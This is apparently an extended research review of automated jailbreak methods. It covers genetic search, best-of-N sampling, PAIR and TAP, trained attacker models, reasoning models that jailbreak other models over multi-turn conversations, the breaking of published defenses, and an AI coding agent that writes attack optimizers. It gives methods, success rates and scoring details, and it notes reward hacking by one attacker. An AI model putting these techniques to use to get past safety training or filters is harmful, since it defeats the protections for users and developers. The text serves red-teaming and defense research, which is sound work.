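AutoDAN, by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, begins with variations of a jailbreak prompt written by a person and exchanges whole sentences between prompts. Its score $S_i$ is the log-probability that the model gives to the target opening after prompt $i$. Apart from the best prompts, which survive unchanged, each prompt becomes a parent with probability

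$$P_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Since $e^{S_i}$ is the target's probability, a prompt that makes the target twice as likely is twice as likely to become a parent. An extended version also scores each word by the average score of the prompts containing it, and replaces near-synonyms in other prompts with high-scoring words. It succeeded on 60.8 percent of requests to Llama 2, compared with 45.4 percent for GCG. Liu and colleagues left out Llama 2's system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, in these tests, and acknowledge that the method did poorly when the model had a strong system prompt.

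AutoDAN depends on many different replies counting as a success. When Hayase and colleagues adapted it to force exact strings from Vicuna, it produced one of the 574 strings, and the extended version produced none. Their own swap search produced 79.1 percent of the strings with shorter suffixes, though it used Vicuna's gradients as a filter and had more queries. Gradient-free methods have also done poorly at forcing random tokens, a test that researchers use to compare attack algorithms written by AI agents.

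### What the starting text contributes

Many gradient-free attacks begin with a template, human-written text that surrounds the request and makes the model more likely to answer. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, measured the template's effect separately. They then used random search on a suffix inside the template to raise the probability of a chosen first token in the model's response. Finally, they repeated the search starting from a suffix that had worked on an easier request. The table shows success rates on 50 requests, as judged by GPT-4.

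| Model | Template alone | With random search | With a reused suffix as the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |

Without the search, the template never worked on the Llama models but always worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the 100 percent success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo is not evidence that the search helps. The choice of template can matter a lot, as it did on R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. The standard template succeeded on 8 percent of requests alone and 12 percent with the search, while a different template succeeded on 90 percent alone and 100 percent with the search.

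Liu and colleagues also tested AutoDAN without its human-written jailbreak. On Llama 2, the jailbreak alone succeeded on 2.3 percent of requests, the basic genetic search without it on 27.3 percent, and the two together on 41.5 percent. Adding mutations proposed by a language model and scoring individual words raised the rate to 60.8 percent. The search without the jailbreak still started from a plain instruction to answer every question, not from random text.

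The initial suffix can matter even when it isn't a handwritten persuasive text. Hayase and colleagues tried to make a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo output specific target strings, spending at most one dollar on API calls per string. When the initial suffix already contained the target, the model output 28 percent of the strings before any search, and 79.6 percent after they had spent at most ten cents on each. When the initial suffix was random, they succeeded on only 2 of 20 strings. Image attacks don't depend on the starting point in this way.

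A poor start probably hurts because the search gets stuck. *ADAPT* found that prompts optimized side by side often ended with very different losses, so it keeps several groups of prompts that don't compete with each other. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that, beyond a certain length, longer suffixes gave worse scores on average even though they offered more tokens to adjust, which also suggests that the search is weak.

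RAILS, which uses no template, succeeded on 90.2 percent of requests to Llama 2 and 92.7 percent of requests to Llama 3 with its full budget of several hundred thousand evaluations and its selection step. Random search with a template reached 82.0 and 95.0 percent in the same comparison. The template therefore saves evaluations, but an attacker who can run enough of them can do without it on these models.

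Knowledge about the model can also replace the template. In a 2024 competition, entrants searched for secret trigger phrases that the organizers had planted in five versions of Llama 2. Andriushchenko and colleagues assumed that training had changed the embeddings of the trigger tokens most, and compared the five versions to find those tokens. This cut the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. With 50 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^8$ possible five-token phrases, compared with $3 \times 10^{22}$ for the full vocabulary. Random search over the shortlists won the competition with phrases almost as effective as the real triggers, but making the shortlists required access to the models' weights.

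### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, the attacker sends up to $N$ random variations of a request, without building on earlier tries, and stops at the first success. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, randomly changed spelling and capitalization, used no template and saw only the replies. With up to 10,000 tries per request, they succeeded on 89 percent of 159 harmful requests to GPT-4o and 78 percent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With up to 100 tries, they succeeded on 41 percent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had answered 0.6 percent of the unchanged requests when asked once. They manually checked the replies that their classifier had flagged, and counted partial answers as successes.

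These results count against the first premise for these 2024 models, since random variations on the original request often succeeded. But when Hughes and colleagues sent a successful variation again, it produced a harmful reply only about 20 percent of the time. Part of the success comes from the randomness with which a model picks its tokens, but changing the text also helps. With 500 tries, changing the text gave 3.5 to 22 times the success rate of repeating the same request.

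Repetition alone can therefore look like an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent each request to open models 100 times without changing it. All of the requests succeeded at least once when judged by keyword matching, and half did when judged by the stricter evaluator. The opposite problem arises if the tries are too similar. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a best-of-N rate is meaningful only if the tries differ, and recommends reporting the share of distinct replies. A model that always picks its most probable token gives the same reply every time the attacker sends the same text.

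Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate (ASR) roughly follows a power law:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = a\,N^{-b}$$

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left-hand side is 0.89 at 100 tries and 0.25 at 10,000, so $b$ is about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in tries divides the left-hand side by about 1.9. Using the first 1,000 tries, Hughes and colleagues predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. They underestimated the rates for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable.

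Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law and explains the curve by differences between requests. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, all $N$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. Averaging over the requests gives

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) = 1 - \big\langle (1-p)^N \big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote the average. Suppose there are two requests, with $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.0001$. After 100 tries, the first has almost certainly succeeded and the second almost certainly hasn't, so the average is about 50 percent. After 10,000 tries it is about 82 percent. Progress looks slow because the easy request succeeds early and the hard one remains.

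In Biroli's model, the logarithm of $p$ approximately follows a bell curve across requests. The exponent then grows slowly with $N$, so failures become rare faster than a fixed power law predicts. This would fit the low predictions by Hughes and colleagues. Biroli used results from up to 100 variations to predict results at 10,000 on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of these tests added noise to the embeddings instead of changing the text, but tests that changed characters showed the same structure.

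### What each query reveals

Most of these methods rely on detecting whether a change helped, and how hard that is depends on what the system returns. Suppose a swap doubles the probability of the desired opening from one in a million to two in a million. An attacker who sees probabilities can detect this by evaluating each version once, but one who sees only replies needs millions of them, because nearly all are refusals either way. The feedback can therefore determine whether the same search is practical, even though the text is equally discrete in both cases.

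Companies can therefore make such attacks harder by returning less information about token probabilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues could run their search on OpenAI's models because the API returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. These probabilities varied between identical queries, which made the search less effective but didn't stop it. Anthropic returned no probabilities, which ruled out this search on Claude. However, suffixes optimized on GPT-4 Turbo, combined with the template, succeeded on every request to Claude 3 Sonnet and none to Claude 3 Opus.

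A moderation classifier often returns a score for each type of harmful content. Hayase and colleagues attacked an OpenAI moderation classifier, using the sum of these scores as the loss. After 2,000 requests, they found a 20-token suffix that kept 99.2 percent of new harmful texts from being flagged. Even without a suffix, the classifier had missed about a third of the full collection of harmful texts.

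*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes defending classifiers that return scores by multiplying the raw scores by a new random positive number at every query. If two classes have raw scores of 2 and 0, the classifier gives the first a probability of 88 percent. Multiplying the scores by 0.5 lowers this to 73 percent, and multiplying them by 1.5 raises it to 95 percent. The label doesn't change, but the shifting probabilities may cause a random search to keep a useless change or reject a good one. An attacker could reduce the noise by averaging over repeated queries, but this would take many more queries.

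The least informative answer to a query is a single bit, such as whether a safeguard blocked the message. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (February 2026) that automated search had succeeded against deployed safeguards with one bit of feedback per query.

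## Language models as the optimizer

In random and genetic searches, a query mostly shows whether a change helped. A language model used as the attacker can also read the target's reply and use it to rewrite its message. Suppose the attacker must get a chatbot to write "umbrella" without using that word itself. It might first ask how to stay dry in the rain. If the reply recommends a raincoat, the attacker can ask what a person without a raincoat could hold overhead. Random token swaps would almost never produce either question, and a score for the first question would not show how to improve it.

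The target's input is as discrete as before, but this attacker doesn't need small steps between tokens, because it proposes whole texts. It also rarely tries nonsense. If its training leaves an average of eight plausible choices for each token, a 20-token text can take $8^{20}$ forms, or about $10^{18}$, instead of $10^{90}$. That is still too many to test, so the attacker has to generate good candidates and get feedback on them.

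*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes the common structure of such attacks as a loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them on the target, selects the most promising, and updates what it uses to generate the next ones, which can be a conversation, a pool of texts or the attacker's own weights.

### Writing and revising messages

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, as both attacker and target. They sampled half a million questions from it, put them to a chatbot version of the same model, and used a classifier to detect offensive replies. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of the questions, or 3.7 percent.

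They then gave the attacker five of the earlier questions as examples each time it wrote a new one. They sampled each example with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive and $T$ is 0.1, so a question with $r = 0.9$ was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with $r = 0.1$. The new questions got offensive replies more often and were about as varied as the old ones.

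*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, a method in which an attacker model revises its message after each reply from the target. A third model, the judge, decides whether the reply counts as a success. If it doesn't, the attacker gets the reply and the verdict, writes an assessment of what to improve, and tries again. Only the attacker is given the history of the exchange, so the target receives each message on its own. PAIR runs 30 of these exchanges in parallel, with at most three attacker messages in each.

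PAIR succeeded on 88 percent of requests to Vicuna, with an average of 10 queries per success, and on 48 percent of requests to GPT-4, with an average of 24. GCG succeeded on 56 percent of requests to Vicuna, using 256,000 evaluations per request. The difference in computation is smaller than the difference between the query and evaluation counts, because each PAIR query involves text from three models, while a GCG evaluation only computes the loss on a short target. But PAIR doesn't need weights or probabilities, and anyone with an account can send a few dozen messages.

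PAIR rarely succeeded against the best-protected models of the time. It worked on 4 percent of requests to Llama 2, 3 percent of those to an early Claude model and none of those to Claude 2. GCG reached only 2 percent on Llama 2 in the same test, far below its rates in other studies, so the test itself was hard.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, which turns PAIR's single line of revisions into a tree. At each step, the attacker writes several variations of each message kept from the previous step. An evaluator model discards those unlikely to work before they reach the target, then scores the target's replies to the rest. The highest-scoring messages are kept for the next step. This resembles beam search, except that each branch is a complete message instead of an unfinished suffix.

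TAP succeeded on 90 percent of requests to GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60 percent and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. Mehrotra and colleagues also tested the method with each part removed in turn. With only one variation per step, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84 to 48 percent. Without the evaluator's discards, the success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries.

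### Training the attacker

PAIR and TAP do not change the attacker's weights, so the attacker starts afresh on every request. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to make high-scoring texts more likely. When Perez and colleagues trained their attacker this way, the share of questions that drew an offensive reply rose from 3.7 to over 40 percent. However, the attacker had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, and 78 percent of its questions contained the word "invisible". A stronger penalty for diverging from the original model kept the attacker's questions more varied but made them less effective. At one penalty strength, they were about as varied and as effective as questions written by paid human adversaries.

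Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained an attacker for a harder task, making the target write an exact text. Running a model forward is easy, so they gave the target many ordinary prompts, recorded its responses, and trained the attacker to guess the prompt from the response. The attacker then usually wrote prompts on the right subject, but these often failed to produce the exact words.

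In the second stage, the attacker wrote several prompts $x$ for each desired text $y$. Li and colleagues measured the probability $p_m(y \mid x)$ that the target model would write $y$, and trained the attacker to produce the prompts that gave higher probabilities. This is the same token-forcing loss that GCG uses to optimize a single suffix, applied here to training the attacker. The training takes a lot of compute, but the attacker can then handle a new text with 25 samples.

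Their objective also rewards variety and penalizes prompts that the target model finds improbable. When both terms have a weight of 1, the ideal attacker writes each prompt with the probability given by Bayes' rule:

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p_m(x)\, p_m(y \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} p_m(x')\, p_m(y \mid x')}$$

Suppose a gibberish prompt has a prior probability of $10^{-40}$ and produces $y$ 90 percent of the time, while an ordinary sentence has a prior probability of $10^{-20}$ and produces $y$ 1 percent of the time. The ideal attacker writes the ordinary sentence about $10^{18}$ times as often, so it searches mainly among readable texts, even if gibberish would work better. In practice, Li and colleagues used smaller weights, which favor success more strongly.

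They tested the attacker on the 574 harmful strings that Zou and colleagues collected, and on 50 harmful requests. The table shows how often at least one of 25 prompts worked. The attacker was trained only against the first model.

| Target | Exact strings | Requests | Requests, attacker first trained on synthetic chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
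| GPT-4o (prompt sent as a user's message) | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

The last column tests whether the attacker relied on jailbreaks written by people, since the ordinary prompts for the first stage came from real conversations and some may have contained them. When Li and colleagues used synthetic conversations instead, the attack on Llama 3.1 8B worked as well as before, so the attacker could learn to break that model without human examples. But its success on Claude disappeared. Much of what transferred to the closed models may therefore have come from attacks that people had already invented.

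### Proposing changes to a text

A language model can also supply the mutations in a genetic search. Nasr and colleagues use a program that keeps a pool of attack texts, repeatedly gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a few of them along with the target's responses, and prompts it to write better ones. The model can change the argument of the whole text, whereas a random mutation replaces a token without regard to the rest.

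The program sorts the texts into a grid by length and by how much they differ from the others, and keeps only the best text in each cell so that the pool doesn't fill with copies of one idea. A second model grades the target's response from 1 to 10. Nasr and colleagues added these grades because a verdict of only success or failure would have turned the method into random search. They also tried a simpler evolutionary algorithm, and doubted that the choice of algorithm mattered much.

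*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) returned to changing single tokens, but used a diffusion language model to choose the replacements. Most language models write from left to right, so they predict a token only from the words before it. A diffusion language model learns to restore hidden tokens anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. In "She put the ___ on to make tea", it can use "tea" to predict "kettle".

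Their method, GCD, keeps the structure of GCG but replaces the gradient:

1. Hide the tokens at some positions of the text.
2. Have the diffusion model list the most probable tokens for each hidden position.
3. Draw candidate texts from these lists, and let the diffusion model fill any remaining gaps in one pass.
4. Compute the target's loss on each candidate, and continue with the best.

Without the third step, the attacker couldn't score a candidate, because an ordinary chatbot can't process text with hidden tokens. GCD never computes the target's gradient, but it needs the probability that the target gives to a chosen output.

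Turbal and colleagues report that their method had the highest success rate of those they compared, and that filters caught its texts less often. The plain-language summary of *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* describes the results as reading like ordinary human writing. If a model without access to the target's gradient can supply a better shortlist of tokens than the gradient does, that would fit the earlier finding that the gradient ranks tokens little better than chance.

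### Twelve defenses and five hundred people

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions used these methods to test 12 published defenses. The defenses relied on added instructions, training on known attacks, filters, or checks that use a secret. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing the defenses on a fixed list of old attacks or with a general-purpose optimizer. Nasr and colleagues instead ran adaptive attacks, choosing the method they expected to work best against each defense. The methods were gradients, reinforcement learning, the genetic search with Gemini, and an online contest with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defenses.

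They judged current gradient attacks unreliable and recommended the three methods that work directly on text. They blamed the unreliability on the discreteness of text and on the large, unpredictable effects of small changes in wording. Gradient attacks could still work in some cases, and against one defense they succeeded 96 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for reinforcement learning.

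The overall result from Nasr and colleagues shows that a defense can stop every attack on a fixed list and still fail against an attacker who knows about the defense. Discreteness did not prevent these failures, although attackers could reach the models behind all 12 defenses only through text. The result doesn't show which attack method is best, because the researchers picked the attack to suit each defense.

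People and an automated search attacked the same 29 scenarios by planting text in material that an AI agent would read. The search succeeded in 69 percent of the scenarios, using up to 800 queries on each. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded. The people had an advantage because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario, while the search had a single run. Results varied a lot between runs, so repeating the search would probably have raised its success rate.

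Comparing the search with individual participants is fairer. Only three of them attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search. By late 2025, automated search was roughly as good as a committed contestant but worse than the best contestant and the crowd as a whole.

The search's success also depended on the model behind the defense. With no defense, the search succeeded in every scenario tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro, after a median of 13 queries, but in 75 percent of scenarios on GPT-5 Mini, after a median of 58. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues expect that more parallel runs would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but they did not test this.

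### Reasoning models that attack on their own

The genetic search relies on a program that people wrote to manage the pool and the scores. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used no such program in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*. They gave a reasoning model a written instruction and a harmful goal, and let it talk to the target for ten turns. Unlike in PAIR, the target's context included the earlier turns, so the attacker could begin with harmless topics and escalate gradually. It could also plan in a scratchpad hidden from the target. Four reasoning models attacked nine targets with 70 goals each.

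The headline success rate of 97.14 percent means that 68 of the 70 goals reached the highest harm score in at least one of the 36 pairings. It is a weak measure of how well any single pairing works. If every pairing succeeded independently on only 10 percent of the goals, about 98 percent of the goals would still reach that score in at least one pairing.

Success depended on both the attacker and the target. Together, the four attackers achieved 90 percent of the goals against DeepSeek-V3, 61 percent against GPT-4o and 2.86 percent, or two goals, against Claude 4 Sonnet. Against the nine targets taken together, DeepSeek-R1 achieved 90 percent of the goals as an attacker and Qwen3 235B achieved 13 percent. Qwen3 often told the target what it was planning, or confused the roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Some failures therefore came from the attacker and don't show that the target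 was robust.

In one control test, Hagendorff and colleagues sent the goals to the targets directly, and the targets rarely produced anything harmful. In another, DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, attacked with the same instructions, and only 4 of 900 replies reached the highest score. Planning ability therefore seems to matter, although this evidence comes from only one model.

The attackers weren't fully autonomous either. A brief order to jailbreak the target didn't work. The successful instructions included advice on handling refusals and a list of persuasive strategies that people had supplied. The attackers mostly chose strategies from that list and adapted them to the conversation, adding little of their own. Flattery, one of the listed strategies, appeared in 85 percent of their messages.

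Hagendorff and colleagues also tested a simple defense in which each message to the target included a reminder to refuse if the conversation had turned harmful. With the reminder, only 5 of 900 messages from DeepSeek-R1 received a reply with the highest score. The defense may be weaker than it looks, because most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in their first tests.

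### The gap between attacker and target

If language models attack by persuasion, more capable attackers should succeed more often, and more capable targets should be harder to fool. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested this on more than 600 pairs of models. They used PAIR, TAP and two other methods, with up to 25 tries per request. They first fine-tuned the attackers to remove their refusals, because many models refuse to act as attackers.

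They measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. If the attacker's share is $a$ and the target's is $t$, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

and the attack success rate (ASR) approximately follows

$$\log\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}} = k\,\delta + b$$

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a line to each target and took the median, which gave $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. For their strongest attacker, which scored 0.62 on the exam, the curve predicts success on about 68 percent of requests to a model that scores 0.40, 31 percent to one that also scores 0.62, and 5 percent to one that scores 0.85.

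A curve fitted only to the Qwen2.5 family also predicted the results on closed reasoning models fairly well. But four early Llama models were much more robust than expected from their exam scores, so capability is not the only thing that protects a target. Panfilov and colleagues attribute the extra robustness to unusually heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse some harmless requests.

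Attacker models' success correlated more strongly with their exam scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with their scores in science and mathematics. We would expect this if the attacks work by persuasion, but it is weak evidence that social skill makes a good attacker, because better models score higher in all these subjects.

Panfilov and colleagues used the median line to forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models improve. They assigned the human attacker an exam score of 0.898. Against a model that scores 0.95, the line predicts success on about 11 percent of requests. An exam score is a crude measure of a person's skill at deception, and people reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, which these automated methods don't do. The forecast also covers only one attacker with a few tries, so hundreds of attackers could still succeed.

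The curve predicts that a model that stays in service will become easier to attack as attackers improve. Against a target scoring 0.85, it predicts a 5 percent success rate for an attacker scoring 0.62 and 31 percent for one that also scores 0.85. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that training can also turn a weak model into a strong attacker. Li and colleagues found that even attackers with 1 billion parameters could learn to jailbreak Llama 3.1 8B. However, attackers trained against one target often do poorly on newer ones.

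News from late 2026 partly fits the forecast. For *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) interviewed Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of Gray Swan, which tests models for the leading laboratories. In the company's first public contest, in 2024, skilled participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Fredrikson said that models had since become substantially more robust and that fewer people were able and willing to attack them.

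He attributed the smaller pool to the technical work of setting up attacks on agents, which browse the web and use tools, rather than to the targets becoming too hard for people to attack. He said an undergraduate could still become competent without years of experience. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the startup Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for the October 2026 contest. Laboratories evidently still expected human attackers to find weaknesses that their own tests had missed.

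### Whether persuasion is optimization

A defender of discreteness could object that these attackers persuade the target, as a human con artist would, instead of searching the space of texts. If so, their success doesn't show that a search can overcome the obstacle discreteness creates.

For PAIR, the first half of the objection has some support. Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and changed the judge, whose verdicts are part of the feedback that the attacker uses to revise its messages. Better judges were better at picking out the most promising message, but the share of requests on which any of the 25 messages worked hardly changed. Chao and colleagues also found it effective to run many short exchanges instead of a few long ones. Both results suggest that PAIR owes more to the attacker's initial ideas than to revision, which makes it closer to informed guessing than to optimization.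 (The attacker still saw the target's replies, so the test of judges doesn't rule out that it learned from those.)

The objection fails for attackers that learn. Training on the target's probabilities raised the success rate of the attacker built by Li and colleagues from 42 to 98 percent on harmful requests, with the same number of tries. Nasr and colleagues describe a similar rise during reinforcement learning. Their training method, GRPO, samples a group of texts with scores $r_1, \ldots, r_G$ and changes the attacker's weights according to each text's advantage:

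$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If four texts score 1, 1, 1 and 5, the last has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so the attacker becomes more likely to write texts like the last one. If all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. Against one defense, the target refused every early attempt and the scores stayed uniformly low. Once a few texts partly succeeded, the attacker quickly refined them into one that worked. Against other defenses, the scores rose gradually. In both cases, feedback led the attacker to texts that it could not write at the start.

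The second half of the objection changes the claim. The third premise ruled out every other kind of guidance, including knowledge of how language works, so an attacker who avoids the obstacle of discreteness refutes the premise just as fully as one who overcomes it. This leaves only the narrower claim that discreteness makes gradient descent hard.

The objection is right that the attacks exploit different weaknesses. The panda image works because thousands of tiny changes add up inside the network, which can happen even if the network is good at recognizing pandas, whereas a persuasive message works because the target misjudges what it is being asked to do. Developers may be able to train that misjudgment away as models improve, and the low success rates on Claude 4 Sonnet are some evidence that they can. If they did, attackers would again need texts that work for no reason a reader could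 see, and the difficulty of searching over tokens would matter more than it does now.

### What language attackers do badly

An attacker that relies on meaning has little to guide it when the desired output is meaningless. Turbal and colleagues note that PAIR and TAP have limited ability to force a model to begin its reply with particular text, because they learn from the target model's replies rather than from the loss. If the desired output is ten random tokens, a reply that contains none of them doesn't help the attacker find a message that would produce them.

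The 98.8 percent that Li and colleagues achieved on exact strings doesn't necessarily contradict this, because their attacker trained on the target's probabilities and the strings were ordinary sentences, which a conversation can lead up to. The attacker also learned to tell the target to repeat the desired text. To find other strategies, the researchers trained new attackers with a penalty for prompts that the earlier ones would have written. One learned to begin with a topic or summary from which the desired text followed naturally. Random tokens don't follow naturally from anything, so repetition may be the only strategy that this kind of attacker can find for them.

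Repetition can also mislead the people who run the attack. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker could choose the words that the target should say. It learned to repeat the same string many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This earned a high score but showed nothing about the defense. Such reward hacking is a risk wherever the score only approximates the goal, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

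Rewriting a request can also weaken it. If the attacker softens the wording until the target agrees, the answer may no longer serve the original purpose. Turbal and colleagues call this the jailbreak tax, and designed GCD to avoid it by forcing a fixed opening that restates the request. A swap search avoids it by leaving the request unchanged, but usually produces gibberish.

Numerical search over tokens therefore remains the better tool for forcing a model to produce exact, meaningless outputs. A language model can still help by writing the search program instead of the prompt.

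## AI agents that write attack algorithms

In PAIR and in the genetic search with Gemini, a language model writes the adversarial texts. A language model can also write the program that searches for them. The attacker in the umbrella example has to think up new questions for every new word, whereas a search program can look for a suffix for any word on any model that supplies gradients, without further help from the language model that wrote it. To develop such a program, the language model needs to write code, run it, check the loss and decide what to change, but it doesn't need to be good at persuasion.

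This kind of loop is called autoresearch, after a project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in March 2026, in which a coding agent repeatedly revised the program that trains a small language model. *Claudini* applies the loop to attacks on text. It also compares swap searches, relaxations and gradient-free methods using the same amount of computation and the same targets, a fair comparison that the studies of individual optimizers lacked.

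### Thirty-three methods and one task

The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 working through the programming tool Claude Code, started with working code for 33 earlier attack methods and a record of their results. It then repeated four steps:

1. Read the existing programs and results.
2. Write a new optimizer.
3. Run it under a fixed compute budget.
4. Inspect the loss and choose what to try next.

The main task was to find a 15-token suffix that makes a model output ten random tokens, with no other text in the input. Random targets rule out shortcuts that confound other comparisons. An attacker who wants the word "umbrella" can ask about rain, and an attacker who wants a model to comply often only needs to force the first word of the reply. Neither shortcut helps with ten unrelated tokens, which can't be described more briefly than by listing them. The task also involves no refusals and doesn't depend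 on a judge's scoring, so differences in loss mostly reflect differences between optimizers.

For the same reason, the researchers removed most of the parts that earlier methods included specifically for jailbreaking, such as human-written templates, penalties for refusals, judge models and extra weight on the first target token. They warn that a method that ranks low without these parts can still be a good jailbreak.

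The budget was $10^{17}$ floating-point operations (single arithmetic calculations). Evaluating a model with $N$ parameters on $n$ tokens takes about $2Nn$ operations, and backpropagation takes another $4Nn$. With 7 billion parameters and 25 tokens, one evaluation takes $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ operations, so the budget allows about 290,000 evaluations, slightly more than the 256,000 in the original GCG. Counting operations is fairer than counting steps, because a step of GCG takes far more computation than a step of a relaxation.

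The agent had 100 experiments. It started on Qwen2.5-7B, and the researchers moved it to Llama 2 and then to Gemma 7B when progress stalled. They tested the finished methods on new random targets and on two models the agent had never worked on, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B.

### Reading the losses

The formula in *Claudini* adds up the losses of the ten target tokens, but the algorithms it describes average them, and the reported figures make sense only as averages. To see this, consider a suffix that has no connection with the target. If the model gives token $t$ the probability $p(t)$, the expected loss on a token chosen at random from the whole vocabulary is

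$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_{t=1}^{V} -\ln p(t) \;\ge\; \ln V$$

The two sides are equal only if the model gives every token the same probability. Otherwise the expected loss is higher, because the model is sometimes confident in the wrong token. With two tokens and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the expected loss is 1.20, while $\ln 2$ is 0.69. For the five models, $\ln V$ lies between 10.4 and 12.5, so an unconnected suffix should score at least that much per token, or well over 100 for all ten tokens. The weakest methods score between 10 and 18 on average, which is what we would expect per token if the searches found almost nothing.

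The table shows average losses on new targets. The last row gives $\ln V$, the loss from assigning every token equal probability.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent design, version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |
| Agent design, version 53 | 0.72 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.85 |
| Best earlier method after automatic tuning (swaps) | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
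| Best earlier method, untuned (swaps) | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| GCG (swaps) | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| PGD (relaxation) | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| ADC (relaxation) | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Genetic search (no gradient) | 10.76 | 8.66 | 14.76 | 9.97 | 8.43 | 10.51 |
| GBDA (relaxation) | 11.17 | 12.15 | 13.36 | 7.08 | 11.31 | 11.01 |
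| RAILS (no gradient) | 12.71 | 11.11 | 17.37 | 13.34 | 10.52 | 13.01 |
| Best-of-N (no gradient) | 15.39 | 13.59 | 20.62 | 16.63 | 12.42 | 15.73 |
| Blind guess, $\ln V$ | 11.9 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 11.8 | 11.8 |

A loss of 1.85 corresponds to a typical probability of about 16 percent for each target token. The best untuned swap method is a version of GCG by Li, Guo and colleagues that scales down part of the gradient. It reaches about 4 percent, and plain GCG reaches about 1 percent. On Qwen2.5, version 82 reaches 76 percent.

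*Claudini* describes the agent's designs as consistently better than all earlier methods, which is true of the average over the five models but not of each model. On Llama 2, all ten agent designs in the comparison did worse than the best untuned swap method, and version 82 did worse than plain GCG. On Gemma 2 2B, unmodified ADC beat all ten. On Gemma 7B, version 82 was only slightly ahead of a tuned swap method, with a loss of 2.33 against 2.44. The agent's designs won clearly on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Because the agent never worked on Llama 3, the win there shows that it had not simply fitted its designs to the models it trained on, but the results on Llama 2 show that no single design was best on every model.

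Gradient-free search did very badly. RAILS, essentially GCG without the gradient, had about matched GCG on harmful requests to Llama 2, but with random targets it ended with a higher loss than a blind guess on four of the five models. The gradient therefore helps much more here than in the jailbreak experiments, where it looked like a weak filter. One possible explanation is that the most useful tokens for forcing a random sequence are those in the sequence itself, whereas many more tokens help with a jailbreak. Only ten of Qwen2.5's roughly 152,000 tokens would then help much, and a random swap would pick one of them about once in 15,000 tries, or 19 times in the whole budget, not always in a useful position.

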